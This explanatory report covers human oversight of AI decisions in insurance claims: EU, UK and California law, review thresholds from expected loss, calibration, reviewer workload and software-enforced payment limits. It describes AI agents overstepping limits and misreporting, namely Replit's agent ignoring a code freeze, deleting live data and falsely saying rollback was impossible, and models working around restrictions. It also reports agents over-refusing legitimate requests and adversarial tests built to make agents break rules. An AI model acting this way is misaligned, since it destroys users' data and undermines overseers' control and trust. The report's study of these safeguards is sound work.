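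The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. It therefore applies to Article 14, in Section 2, and Article 26, in Section 3. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III, including life and health insurance pricing, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, gives the same date for the Annex III systems in *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

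EU lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards, which providers would use to show compliance, and to delays in setting up the national bodies responsible for governance and conformity assessment. The deployer's duty to appoint competent overseers is still in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reprints.

They did soften a more general duty. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the skills to make informed decisions about using AI. Now they have to take measures to support the development of that literacy. The difference will matter less for high-risk systems after December 2027, because Article 26 will then separately require training for the people who oversee them. The home insurer's claims software is not high-risk, so only the softer duty applies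 to the insurer.

### Reserving decisions for a human: the GDPR and SCHUFA

European data protection law already restricts automated decisions, whether or not they are on the AI Act's list. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A refusal of credit is the standard example. A denied insurance claim would probably qualify too, because it determines what the insurer owes under a contract.

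The article makes exceptions that let an organisation automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, including health data.

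The contract exception applies only when an automated decision is necessary, not merely convenient. An insurer that could have an adjuster decide claims at reasonable cost will struggle to show that it needs software to decide them without a human. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article so that an organisation could rely on the exception even if a human could have made the decision.

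European data protection authorities stated in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Having an employee click "approve" is therefore not enough to stop a decision from being "solely" automated. Oversight has to be more than a token gesture. The person carrying it out needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An adjuster who looks only at the recommended figure would fail the last condition.

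The EU Court of Justice ruled on a harder case, SCHUFA (C-634/21), on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely a person is to repay and supplies the score to lenders. A lender refused an applicant a loan after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked SCHUFA about the data behind the assessment, it outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

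SCHUFA's description of its score would place it at support, or at most augmentation, on the three-level scale. The Court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

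The Court treated the score as a decision because the applicant could not otherwise get an explanation from either company. If only the lender's refusal counted, the lender could not explain the score because it doesn't know how the score works, and SCHUFA would deny having decided anything. The ruling places the duties on SCHUFA, which can explain the score. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people do not have to object before it protects them.

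Under SCHUFA, the label on a system matters much less than what people do with its output. If an insurer refuses nearly every claim that an outside vendor's fraud score puts above 90, the score could itself be an automated decision, even though an investigator signs each refusal. The ruling leaves open how much reliance on a score counts as relying on it "strongly". A high rate of agreement is suspicious but not conclusive, since an investigator who examines every file carefully will also agree with an accurate score most of the time. The ruling's reach is also less clear when one company both calculates the score and makes the decision. The person can then demand an explanation from that company, so the gap that concerned the Court doesn't arise, and the main question is again whether the employee's involvement is more than token.

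### How the UK and California define human involvement

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When organisations judge whether involvement is meaningful, they must consider, among other things, how far the decision is reached by profiling. The Act does not list what makes involvement meaningful, but it lets the government specify by regulation which cases do or don't qualify.

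UK organisations may now automate most significant decisions, provided they tell people about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The old prohibition still applies, with exceptions, to decisions based wholly or partly on sensitive data. A UK insurer therefore has more freedom to automate a claim for a damaged ceiling than one for a back injury, because the injury claim involves health data.

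California's privacy regulator defined human involvement more exactly in its rules on automated decision-making technology. A business avoids these rules only if its human reviewer knows how to interpret and use the technology's output, reviews and analyses the output along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses already using the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

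The second condition in California's definition concerns what the reviewer does in each case, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act concerns what the reviewer could do. An employee who accepts three hundred recommendations an hour has twelve seconds for each. Even if well trained and free to reject any of them, that employee could hardly analyse the output and the other evidence in that time. California's definition would therefore exclude some reviewers who seem adequate when judged only on competence and authority. Like the AI Act, it has no condition about incentives.

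California still allows an automated decision that fails the definition, but the business must notify people beforehand, explain the decision on request and, in general, let them opt out. A business can avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision. The rules cover significant decisions, including those about lending, employment, housing and healthcare services, but not insurance.

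### Medical necessity and the Connecticut proposal

California has a much firmer rule for health insurers. Before paying for treatment, they often check whether it is medically necessary, a process called utilisation review. Under Senate Bill 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, an AI system or other software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may determine medical necessity. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

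The words "delay" and "modify" extend the rule beyond denials. An insurer can't have software cut a doctor's request for twelve physiotherapy sessions to six and call the result an approval, nor can it have software leave the request in a queue. A reviewer may still use AI, but the software must take account of the patient's own clinical information and may not rely only on data about a group, such as the average stay after a hip replacement.

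The usual reading is that software may still approve care by itself, since an approval doesn't deny, delay or modify care. The sentence reserving determinations of medical necessity for professionals could support a stricter reading, because an approval can rest on such a determination too. Allowing automatic approvals makes sense if the purpose is to protect patients from wrongful refusals, but it doesn't stop insurers from paying for unnecessary treatment.

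SB 1120 also specifies the reviewer's profession, whereas the GDPR guidelines, the AI Act and California's privacy rules leave the organisation to judge whether its reviewer knows enough. An examiner can verify a licence more easily than competence, but a licence doesn't guarantee attention. A physician who signs refusals without opening the records meets the licence requirement but breaches the duty to consider the patient's circumstances.

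Connecticut has proposed ongoing testing of insurers' AI. Testing can reveal patterns that no reviewer would notice in a single file, such as a model underpaying older customers by 4 percent on average. It can't show whether a particular claim is underpaid, so it complements a requirement for human review but doesn't replace it.

The table compares the rules that set conditions for the human.

| Source | Legal force | What the human must be able to do | Decisions barred from automation |
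|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Board, June 2026 draft | Voluntary | Intervene, with sufficient ability, authority and incentive | None |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding on high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Understand, monitor and interpret the system, override its output and stop it | Acting on a remote biometric identification that two people have not confirmed, with exceptions |
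| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding | Consider all the relevant data and change the decision, according to the guidelines | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with three exceptions |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Binding | Take a meaningful part in the decision, which the Act leaves largely undefined | Significant decisions based on sensitive data, with exceptions |
| California's privacy rules | Binding, with a deadline of 1 January 2027 for existing uses | Interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information and change the decision | None, but people have rights to notice, explanation and usually an opt-out |
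| California's SB 1120 | Binding on health insurers | Determine medical necessity from the patient's own history and circumstances, as a licensed professional | Denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity |

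## How is a decision given its level and its threshold?

Where the law leaves the choice open, an organisation has to choose a level of oversight for each kind of decision. If the AI may act, the organisation also has to set a threshold for sending cases to a person. It chooses the level mostly by judgement, with some help from checklists and matrices. A short calculation can give the threshold, but its accuracy depends on the estimates used.

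### Factors that determine the level

In August 2026, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best gave US insurance supervisors five factors to consider, according to NAIC minutes. The presentation was for discussion and did not change how AM Best rates insurers.

- **Impact:** how important the decision is, and whether the output directly affects a consumer or a financial result.
- **Autonomy:** how much the system can do on its own.
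- **Explainability:** whether the company can explain why the system produced a result or took an action.
- **Speed of change:** whether the system changes gradually, through drift in its performance, or suddenly, through a vendor's update.
- **Dependence on a vendor:** whether the insurer can test, challenge or override the system independently.

Imsirovic illustrated the first two with four uses of AI. A research assistant for underwriters has little impact and little autonomy. Claim summaries for adjusters have more impact, so the adjuster needs enough information, time and authority to question them. Software that makes narrowly defined changes to existing policies has more autonomy, but its errors are mostly operational. An agent that routes and pays claims has both autonomy and impact, so it needs the strictest controls.

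Reversibility is not among the five, although Imsirovic asked whether an insurer could contain and reverse the policy software's errors. Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, stressed this concern at the same meeting. An employee can correct a chatbot's misinformation to a customer, but a company may never recover if an agent deletes its claims records to free storage space. Reversibility deserves a separate rating because it can differ between decisions of equal size. An insurer can probably recover $1,000 overpaid to a long-standing customer, but not $1,000 sent to a fraudster who has closed the account.

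Autonomy is an awkward factor to use in setting the level of oversight, because the level is supposed to determine how autonomous the system is. As with ratings of inherent risk, it is more useful to ask what the system could do with its current access if nobody intervened. The matrix that Kandikatla and Radeljić propose has a similar problem, because it combines the consequence of a wrong decision with the AI's influence on that decision. A bank's loan model rates high on both, so a loan officer must make the final decision. But if officers begin to weigh other evidence, the model's influence falls to medium and the matrix prescribes weaker oversight. An organisation can avoid this by rating the influence the AI would have without the oversight.

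The last two of AM Best's factors mean that a level can go out of date. Imsirovic told the supervisors that when the UK's AI Security Institute gave leading models ten times as much computing power in simulated cyberattacks, their performance improved by 59 percent without any retraining. An insurer should therefore reassess a level when it gives a model new tools, wider permissions or more time, as well as when it replaces the model. Changes by a vendor are harder to notice. PYMNTS reported that another NAIC working group has been considering a proposal to let regulators ask for vendors' change logs while insurers stay responsible for testing the products. Without such a log, an insurer has a good reason to keep a person approving decisions that it might otherwise automate.

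### A delegation matrix

*HAIF* (Bara, 2026) describes an explicit method for combining factors, meant for teams that delegate work to AI. The team rates each task on structuredness (how well defined the inputs, constraints and expected output are), verifiability (how feasible it is to check the output), consequence of error, and the AI's demonstrated capability on that type of task, which can be unproven, emerging, established or mature. The ratings place the task in one of four tiers or rule out using AI for it.

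| Structuredness, verifiability, capability | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high, mature | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| High, high, established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| High, medium, established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium, medium, established | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium, medium, emerging | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| Low structuredness or low verifiability | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | No AI |
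| Capability unproven | Tier 1, as a pilot | Tier 1, as a pilot | No AI |

At Tier 1 the AI assists a person who does the work, which is closest to support. At Tier 2 the AI produces the output and a person reviews all of it before delivery, as in augmentation. Tiers 3 and 4 are both automation. At Tier 3 people check a sample of the output afterwards. At Tier 4 they handle exceptions, monitor the boundaries and audit periodically.

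The first of three insurance examples is a $200 claim for food spoiled in a power cut. The claim arrives on a standard form, so structuredness is high, and software can compare it with the electricity company's record of the outage, so verifiability is high too. If the AI has a long record of handling such claims well, its capability is mature. Bara reserves low consequence for internal errors, so even a small payment to a customer rates as medium. These ratings put the claim in Tier 3, which means automatic payment with a sample checked later.

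The $1,550 ceiling claim is less clear-cut because an adjuster has to interpret photographs and an invoice. It rates medium on structuredness, verifiability and consequence, and the AI's capability is established, so it belongs in Tier 2, where the AI recommends a payment and an adjuster decides. If the insurer had only just begun to see good results on water damage, the claim would drop to Tier 1.

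Denying a fire claim on suspicion of arson has little structure and serious legal consequences, so the matrix bars AI altogether, even from summarizing the file, which support would allow. The insurer could rate the summary as a separate task. It would then be Tier 1, with medium structuredness and verifiability, an established capability and high consequence.

Bara's matrix has gaps, such as the lack of a row for highly structured, moderately verifiable work by a mature system. Bara also departs from the matrix in an example where a software team puts a documentation task at Tier 2, although the nearest row, for emerging capability and medium consequence, gives Tier 1. Nobody has yet tested the framework in the field, and Bara describes its numbers as estimates that need calibration.

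The rules for moving between tiers may be more useful than the matrix. Bara recommends at least three work cycles before a task moves from Tier 1 to Tier 2, five more before Tier 3 and another eight before Tier 4. With two-week cycles, reaching Tier 4 takes at least 32 weeks. Demotion is immediate after a critical error or if the team lacks the capacity to check the work, and any team member can trigger it. It makes sense for demotion to be faster than promotion, because one serious error can show that a system is unreliable, whereas evidence of reliability accumulates slowly.

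Numerical risk scores still depend on judgement. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), a protocol from Santander's AI Lab, scores a job role from 0 to 1 on lost expertise, reduced resilience, regulatory exposure and damage to trust. The tests run in that order, and a role passes each by scoring below 0.70. In the paper's example, a UK loan-approval role scores about 0.85 for regulatory exposure, so the AI executes decisions while a person supervises. Kandikatla and Radeljić would have a loan officer decide. The order of the tests also affects the result, because a role that fails on regulatory exposure never reaches the test of trust, where a failure would have left the decision with a human. The lab's experts chose the weights and cut-offs, and the protocol allows other organisations to choose their own.

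Whatever method an organisation uses, it needs to state when a case leaves its normal level. Li and Zhao (2026) point out in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* that "Complex cases go to a human" is too vague because it leaves complexity undefined. They recommend naming the fact the system could not establish. The insurer might refer a claim when the software can't determine whether a leak was sudden or gradual, and the adjuster then knows what to find out. If the condition concerns money, it can be a specific amount.

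### From expected loss to a payment limit

Suppose the AI proposes to pay a claim. Let p be the probability that the proposal is wrong, and L the loss if the insurer carries out a wrong proposal. Let c be the cost of a review, including the adjuster's time, overheads and the delay to the customer. Let d be the detection rate, the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer catches.

If the insurer pays without a review, its expected loss is p × L. If an adjuster reviews the proposal first, the insurer spends c and still loses money on the errors that the adjuster misses. The expected cost is then c + (1 − d) × p × L. Review is cheaper when

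p × d × L > c.

The left side is the loss that a review prevents on average. Dividing both sides by p × d shows that review is worthwhile when L exceeds the threshold c / (p × d).

With a review cost of $20, a detection rate of 0.8 and an error probability of 2 percent, the threshold is 20 / (0.02 × 0.8), or $1,250. If the insurer loses the whole amount of a wrong payment, it should let the AI pay claims up to $1,250 and send larger ones to an adjuster. For the $1,550 ceiling claim, a review costs $20 and prevents an average loss of $24.80, so it is narrowly worth doing. The $2,000 limit in earlier examples would be right if adjusters caught half of the errors.

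Many wrong payments lose only part of the amount. If the typical error is an overpayment equal to a fifth of the payment, L is that fifth and the limit rises to $6,250. Wrongful denials need a separate calculation, because the loss may include a complaint, a lawsuit and the harm to the customer.

The insurer can also apply the formula to each claim, using that claim's own error probability. An $800 claim with a 10 percent chance of error is worth reviewing, because the expected saving is $64. A $4,000 claim with a 0.4 percent chance isn't, because the expected saving is $12.80. A fixed payment limit would treat both claims wrongly, but it is easier to enforce and doesn't rely on the AI's estimate for a single case. An insurer could use both, with the fixed limit as a ceiling.

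The calculation extends a pattern recognition result from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which describes the best rule for when a system should reject a case instead of classifying it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) restates the rule as abstaining when the expected loss from the system's best answer exceeds the loss from rejection. If an error has loss L and a rejection has loss c, the system should abstain when p × L > c, which is the formula above with a perfect reviewer. *Answer or Abstain* (2026), a mathematical study of learning with a confidence threshold, builds on Chow's work and sets the penalty for an error at K times the penalty for an abstention.

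*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies the same reasoning to language models that can either act or escalate to a human. If a wrong action is four times as bad as an escalation, the model should act only when it is at least 75 percent likely to be right. For the ceiling claim, allowing for a detection rate of 0.8, the threshold is about 98.4 percent.

They also tested when eight models would escalate a decision, using records of human decisions such as loan approvals and online comment moderation. They told the models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, but gave no information about costs. They estimate that GPT-5-mini would escalate half its cases when a prediction was 53 percent likely to be correct, and GPT-5-nano, from the same company, when it was 91 percent likely. An organisation that lets the model decide when to escalate therefore adopts a threshold that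 nobody chose.

Giving models the costs helped some more than others. For Qwen3.5-9B, it raised the share of correct escalation decisions only from 62.0 to 63.9 percent, but adding extended reasoning raised it to 78.8 percent. After the researchers trained the model to calculate the expected cost explicitly, it made almost no mistakes when given the accuracy figure. Without that figure, it made up estimates and its score fell to about 84 percent. The calculation takes one line of code, so it is safer to leave it to ordinary software and concentrate on estimating the inputs.

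### When reviewers miss more errors

If the detection rate falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the threshold rises from $1,250 to $5,000. Poor review weakens the case for sending claims to people, because the insurer still pays $20 for each review but catches fewer errors. Detection rates vary widely in experiments, so poor review is a realistic concern.

The threshold is higher only because the insurer has lost a good way of catching the AI's errors. The AI is still wrong 2 percent of the time, so the higher threshold doesn't justify automating claims up to $5,000. The table shows the expected cost for a $3,000 claim, assuming an error loses the whole amount.

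| Arrangement | Cost of review | Expected loss from remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | $60 | $60 |
| Careful review, detection rate 0.8 | $20 | $12 | $32 |
| Poor review, detection rate 0.2 | $20 | $48 | $68 |
| A glance, detection rate 0.04 | $1 | $57.60 | $58.60 |

When review is poor, the formula correctly shows that dropping it saves $8 per claim. Restoring careful review would save $36, which is $28 more. Over 10,000 such claims, the insurer could therefore spend up to $280,000 on better screens, training or staffing and be no worse off than if it dropped review. Automating the claims makes sense only if the insurer can't improve detection at a reasonable price and the remaining losses are acceptable.

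The glance in the last row also has a threshold of $1,250, because its cost and detection rate are both one twentieth of those for a careful review. But it prevents only $2.40 of loss per claim, compared with $48 for the careful review. The formula shows whether a kind of review is better than none, but not which kind is best. An insurer that relied on the formula alone could rush its adjusters, measure a low detection rate and use the result to justify removing them.

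### Checking the error probability

The threshold is wrong if p is wrong. A system's error probabilities are calibrated if they match how often it errs. For example, about 2 in 100 proposals with an estimated 2 percent chance of error should turn out to be wrong.

To check this, the insurer can draw a random sample of 1,000 proposals rated at 2 percent and have experienced adjusters settle each claim from the full file without seeing the AI's figure. If the rating is accurate, the adjusters should find about 20 wrong proposals, though chance could easily produce anything from 11 to 29. If they find 50, the error probability is closer to 5 percent and the payment limit should be $500. The insurer then repeats the check for proposals rated at 1 percent, 5 percent and so on. Small samples are not much use, because a sample of 100 would contain no errors about 13 percent of the time even if the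 true rate was 2 percent.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's belief about its own accuracy from how often it escalated when it had no accuracy information. By that measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. The researchers also proved that, in their mathematical model of the decision, consistent overconfidence or underconfidence raises the expected loss, because an overconfident system acts too often and an underconfident one wastes reviewers' time.

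A model's estimate of its own accuracy can be close on average but far off for particular kinds of decision. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80 percent, close to the true 78 percent, but it was as much as 38 percentage points too low in some loan-approval conditions and as much as 27 points too high in some content-moderation ones. An insurer should therefore check calibration separately for water damage, theft and other types of claim, especially near the payment limit. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The insurer could, for example, set a lower limit for stolen jewellery than for burst pipes.

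Random samples must include the claims that the AI paid by itself. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns whether an answer was right only when an expert reviews it. If early results lead the system to overestimate accuracy on a type of case, it stops referring those cases and never receives the evidence that would correct the estimate. The paper's algorithm avoids this by assuming the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the reviews so far, so it refers more cases until it has enough evidence. An insurer can get a similar benefit by auditing some automatic payments. For Tier 3, Bara suggests sampling 20 percent of outputs at first if a team has no historical data, then reducing the share as the error rate becomes clear.

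### Costs that the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out the correct proposals that reviewers change into wrong ones. Suppose an adjuster does this with 1 percent of correct proposals, and each such mistake loses as much as an error by the AI. Review then prevents an average loss of 1.6 percent of the payment but adds a loss of 0.98 percent, so the threshold rises from $1,250 to about $3,230. If adjusters wrongly change 2 percent of correct proposals, review does more harm than good at any payment amount, because there are 49 correct proposals for every wrong one. An insurer therefore has to measure this rate as well as the detection rate.

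Some losses are not only financial. A family that waits months for a wrongly denied ceiling repair may have to move out, and a patient who is refused treatment may not recover. Franc and colleagues note that the cost of rejection is hard to define when its units differ from those of the cost of an error. In the two alternatives they describe, an organisation either sets a maximum error rate for automatic decisions and automates as many as possible within it, or sets the share of decisions to automate and minimises the errors among them. Both lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, which accepts cases below a certain level of risk and rejects those above it.

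A maximum error rate avoids assigning a value to a denied treatment, but it limits only the average risk. If an insurer allows one error in 1,000 automatic decisions, very safe cases can offset riskier ones, so someone just inside the cut-off may face a risk of one in 200. If the insurer considers that unfair, it also needs a limit on each person's risk.

Irreversible actions are also a poor fit for an expected-loss calculation. To decide whether an agent may delete claims records unaided, the insurer would have to multiply an enormous loss by a tiny probability of error that it can't verify. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the probability is below one in a million would take about three million deletions without an error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead gives a rule that sends a case to a person if the system's confidence is too low, if the action is irreversible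 or if its cost exceeds a spending limit. Any one of these is enough, so an irreversible action goes to a person even when the system's confidence is high.

The law can also override the calculation. California's rule on medical necessity applies however small the sum and however accurate the model.

### Reviewer capacity

A threshold also has to produce a workload that people can manage. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends translating a threshold's rates into an expected number of human cases, because a percentage alone doesn't define an operating policy. Suppose an insurer receives 20,000 claims a day and its rule refers 15 percent of them. At six minutes each, those 3,000 cases take 300 hours. If an adjuster can review carefully for six hours a day, the insurer needs 50 adjusters, each handling 60 cases.

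With only 30 adjusters, the insurer has 180 hours a day and can review 1,800 cases, so the backlog grows by 1,200 a day. If managers insist on clearing all 3,000, each case gets 3.6 minutes, and the detection rate that justified the threshold probably no longer holds.

Tiredness has a similar effect. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, more than three times the typical load. They built a system that takes the reviewer's accumulated workload into account when deciding whether to refer a case. It outperformed systems that assume constant human accuracy, but the reviewers were simulated, so the size of the benefit with real adjusters is uncertain. The simulated reviewers' accuracy improved during a short warm-up and then declined, in one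 version from a peak of 100 percent to 70 percent.

An insurer that can't review everything should first review the cases where it expects to prevent the largest loss. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) addresses this situation, where the constraint is how fast people can process cases, not the price of each review. Suppose the 1,800th case on the insurer's list is the last it can review and has an expected saving of $35. That $35 becomes the effective cost of a review, because reviewing a less valuable case would displace this one. With p at 2 percent and d at 0.8, the payment limit rises to about $2,190. Reviewing the next case on the list would save nearly $35 and cost $20, so the insurer would gain almost $15 by finding the capacity for it. The higher limit reflects a shortage of adjusters, and the insurer should lower it once it has hired more.

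Saketos and colleagues adjust the threshold continuously. Their model adds a penalty for each case waiting for an expert, so the system refers fewer cases as the queue grows. In their simulations, this made a large difference when cases arrived faster than experts could review them, and none when experts kept up. But the model assumes that experts are always right, and when the queue is full, the system has to accept the AI's answer, however doubtful. An insurer using this system would automatically pay the riskiest claims on its busiest days.

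*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, risk tier and period. If the load exceeds that maximum, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. This is the better default when a wrong decision is costly or irreversible, although customers will have to wait. For small payments that the insurer can recover, temporarily raising the limit may do less harm than a long queue. Before a backlog develops, managers should choose between these responses and cap how far the limit can rise, however long the queue becomes.

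## How can a limit be enforced by the system that routes decisions?

An insurer that sets a $1,250 limit on automatic payments can write it in a manual, in the model's instructions, or in the software that sends payments to the bank. Only the software can stop a payment. The model's instructions, usually called its prompt, are text that influences its output, as do the claim form, the invoice and everything else it processes. The prompt makes a payment over the limit less likely, but if the model orders $1,300 anyway and the software doesn't enforce the limit, the bank will pay it.

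### Limits in instructions and limits in software

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent breaks rules that are written in its prompt. The study ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in simulated business systems with rules such as a maximum transfer, forbidden hours and dual approval. A second model wrote requests intended to make the agent break a rule. The agent always had permission to use the tool, so only the details of a call could break the rule, such as a transfer of more than $500. Without the rules, the agent carried out a forbidden call in more than 98 percent of these cases. With the rules in its prompt, it did so in 13 to 15 percent, and it also refused about 9 percent of legitimate requests. An insurer should see a lower rate in ordinary work because few claimants write requests designed to defeat a rule, but those claimants are the ones it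 most needs to stop.

An agent may also lack the facts it needs to obey a limit. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), adding the organisation's rules to the prompt reduced violations from 286 to 122 of 300 risky cases. The researchers deliberately withheld the details needed to apply those rules. An agent told not to pay suppliers under investigation can't comply if it doesn't know which suppliers those are, but software that checks the payment can look that up.

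Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, compared written limits with limits enforced by software. They work for Skilder, which sells such software, and they tested a simulation of it. Every customer-service agent received the same written policy, which allowed a refund only after the agent had offered a subscription extension and then a credit. Without a software check, agents paid the refund too early in 9, 18 or 5 of 30 runs, depending on how the researchers gave them their tools. When software checked the order of the steps, no agent paid too early in two sets of 30 runs. The software blocked attempts in 20 of those 60 runs, and in 14 of the 20 the agent then completed a valid refund.

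Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had sometimes worked around restrictions during evaluations and internal use.

The best-known failure of a written limit happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an instruction to make no further changes. According to SaaStr, the agent kept changing code despite repeated instructions, including eleven warnings in capital letters. It then deleted the live business data. It could do this because it had direct access to the production database, which holds live data. SaaStr had not realised that development work used the same database.

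The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation of development and production databases "to prevent this categorically", Tom's Hardware reported. The separation was still in beta when heise online's *Artificial intelligence* described it. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, while published applications use the production one. This separation protects the live data even if the agent ignores every warning.

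### One payment, step by step

Suppose the insurer's agent concludes that the ceiling claim justifies a payment of $1,550. In a system that enforces limits, the agent can only request payments, not make them. The system handles each request in five steps.

1. The agent fills in a structured request with the action (pay), the claim number, the amount and the payee's account. The software rejects a request with missing or extra fields. The agent can attach its reasons for an adjuster to read, but they don't affect the routing. A claimant therefore gains nothing by writing "urgent, already approved" on an invoice.
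2. The request reaches the enforcement point, which holds the credentials for the payment system, such as a password or digital key. The agent has no copy. The enforcement point looks up the amount claimed, the policyholder's share of the loss, the registered bank account and today's earlier payments in the insurer's own records. A separate program, which the insurer has calibrated, supplies the estimated probability that the proposal is wrong.
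3. The enforcement point compares these facts with the current version of a rule table, say version 12. Each version has a number and a start date, so an examiner can later establish which limits applied to the payment.
4. The table gives one of three outcomes: execute the action, refer it to a named role, or refuse it. Because $1,550 is above the automatic limit, the enforcement point refers the payment to a claims adjuster and waits. The adjuster sees the exact payment next to the invoice and photographs, and approves it.
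5. The enforcement point writes a log entry with the request, the facts it looked up, the table version, the rule that applied, the outcome and the adjuster's name. Only then does it instruct the bank, and it adds the bank's reply afterwards. If it logged the payment only after making it, a crash in between could leave a payment with no record.

*POLAR* (2026), a design for agents that use tools, has the same three outcomes under the names approve, veto and escalate.

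### A rule table for claims

Version 12 might contain the six rules below. The enforcement point applies the first one that matches. The $1,250 limit comes from the earlier calculation, and the other amounts are illustrative.

| Rule | Proposed action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payment to an account other than the policyholder's registered one | Refuse |
| 2 | Payment above $5,000 | Refer to a claims adjuster and a senior adjuster, who must both sign |
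| 3 | Denial, or payment of less than the claim minus the policyholder's share | Refer to a claims adjuster |
| 4 | Payment of up to $1,250, if the estimated error is at most 2% and the payee's automatic total for the day stays within $2,500 | Execute |
| 5 | Any other payment of up to $5,000 | Refer to a claims adjuster |
| 6 | Anything else | Refuse |

The order of the rules matters because if rule 3 came before rule 2, an $8,000 payment on a $20,000 claim would count as a partial denial and need only one signature.

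Here is how the table would route five claims, all with the correct bank account.

| Claim | Proposal | Estimated error | Rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoiled food | Pay $200 | 0.5% | 4 | Paid automatically |
| Broken fence | Pay $1,100 | 4% | 5 | Claims adjuster |
| A landlord's third storm claim that day | Pay $900 | 1% | 5 | Claims adjuster |
| Kitchen fire | Pay $7,200 | 0.4% | 2 | Two signatures |
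| Stolen bicycle | Deny $400 | 0.3% | 3 | Claims adjuster |

The landlord owns three flats that the same storm damaged. The enforcement point has already paid two claims of $900. The third would pass easily on its own, but it would bring the day's automatic total to $2,700, above the $2,500 limit, so it goes to an adjuster. An adjuster who sees all three claims may well approve the third, but might also notice if someone were splitting a $2,700 bill into three. The software has to add each payment to the total before it considers the next claim. If it compared three simultaneous claims with a total of zero, it would pay them all. A patient fraudster could still collect $2,500 every day, so the insurer might want a weekly limit as well.

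The main purpose of the second signature on the kitchen fire claim is to stop one dishonest adjuster from approving a large payment alone. As a check on the AI, it isn't worth its cost. With a detection rate of 0.8, the first adjuster's review prevents an average loss of about $23. If the senior adjuster catches 80 percent of what the first one missed, the second review prevents less than $5 in further losses on average and costs another $20.

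### Six properties and the failures they prevent

The enforcement point must check every action, or the agent can get around the limits in the table. For example, an agent that can also email payment instructions to the bank can avoid the $1,250 limit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, compares six places for the check. A check next to the model can examine the amount, but a second agent could bypass it by calling the payment tool directly. A check at the payment service is harder to avoid, but that service often receives only the caller's credentials and no information about the task. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks at several layers. For a simple money limit, the check at the payment service is the most important, because it needs little information about the task.

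Checks are fast enough that speed is little reason to exempt small payments. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a check of airline customer-service rules took a median of 0.72 milliseconds with 32 agents running at once. Surapani and colleagues expect more elaborate checks, such as tracing which document prompted an action, to take tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Even that delay would be unnoticeable in a claim that takes days.

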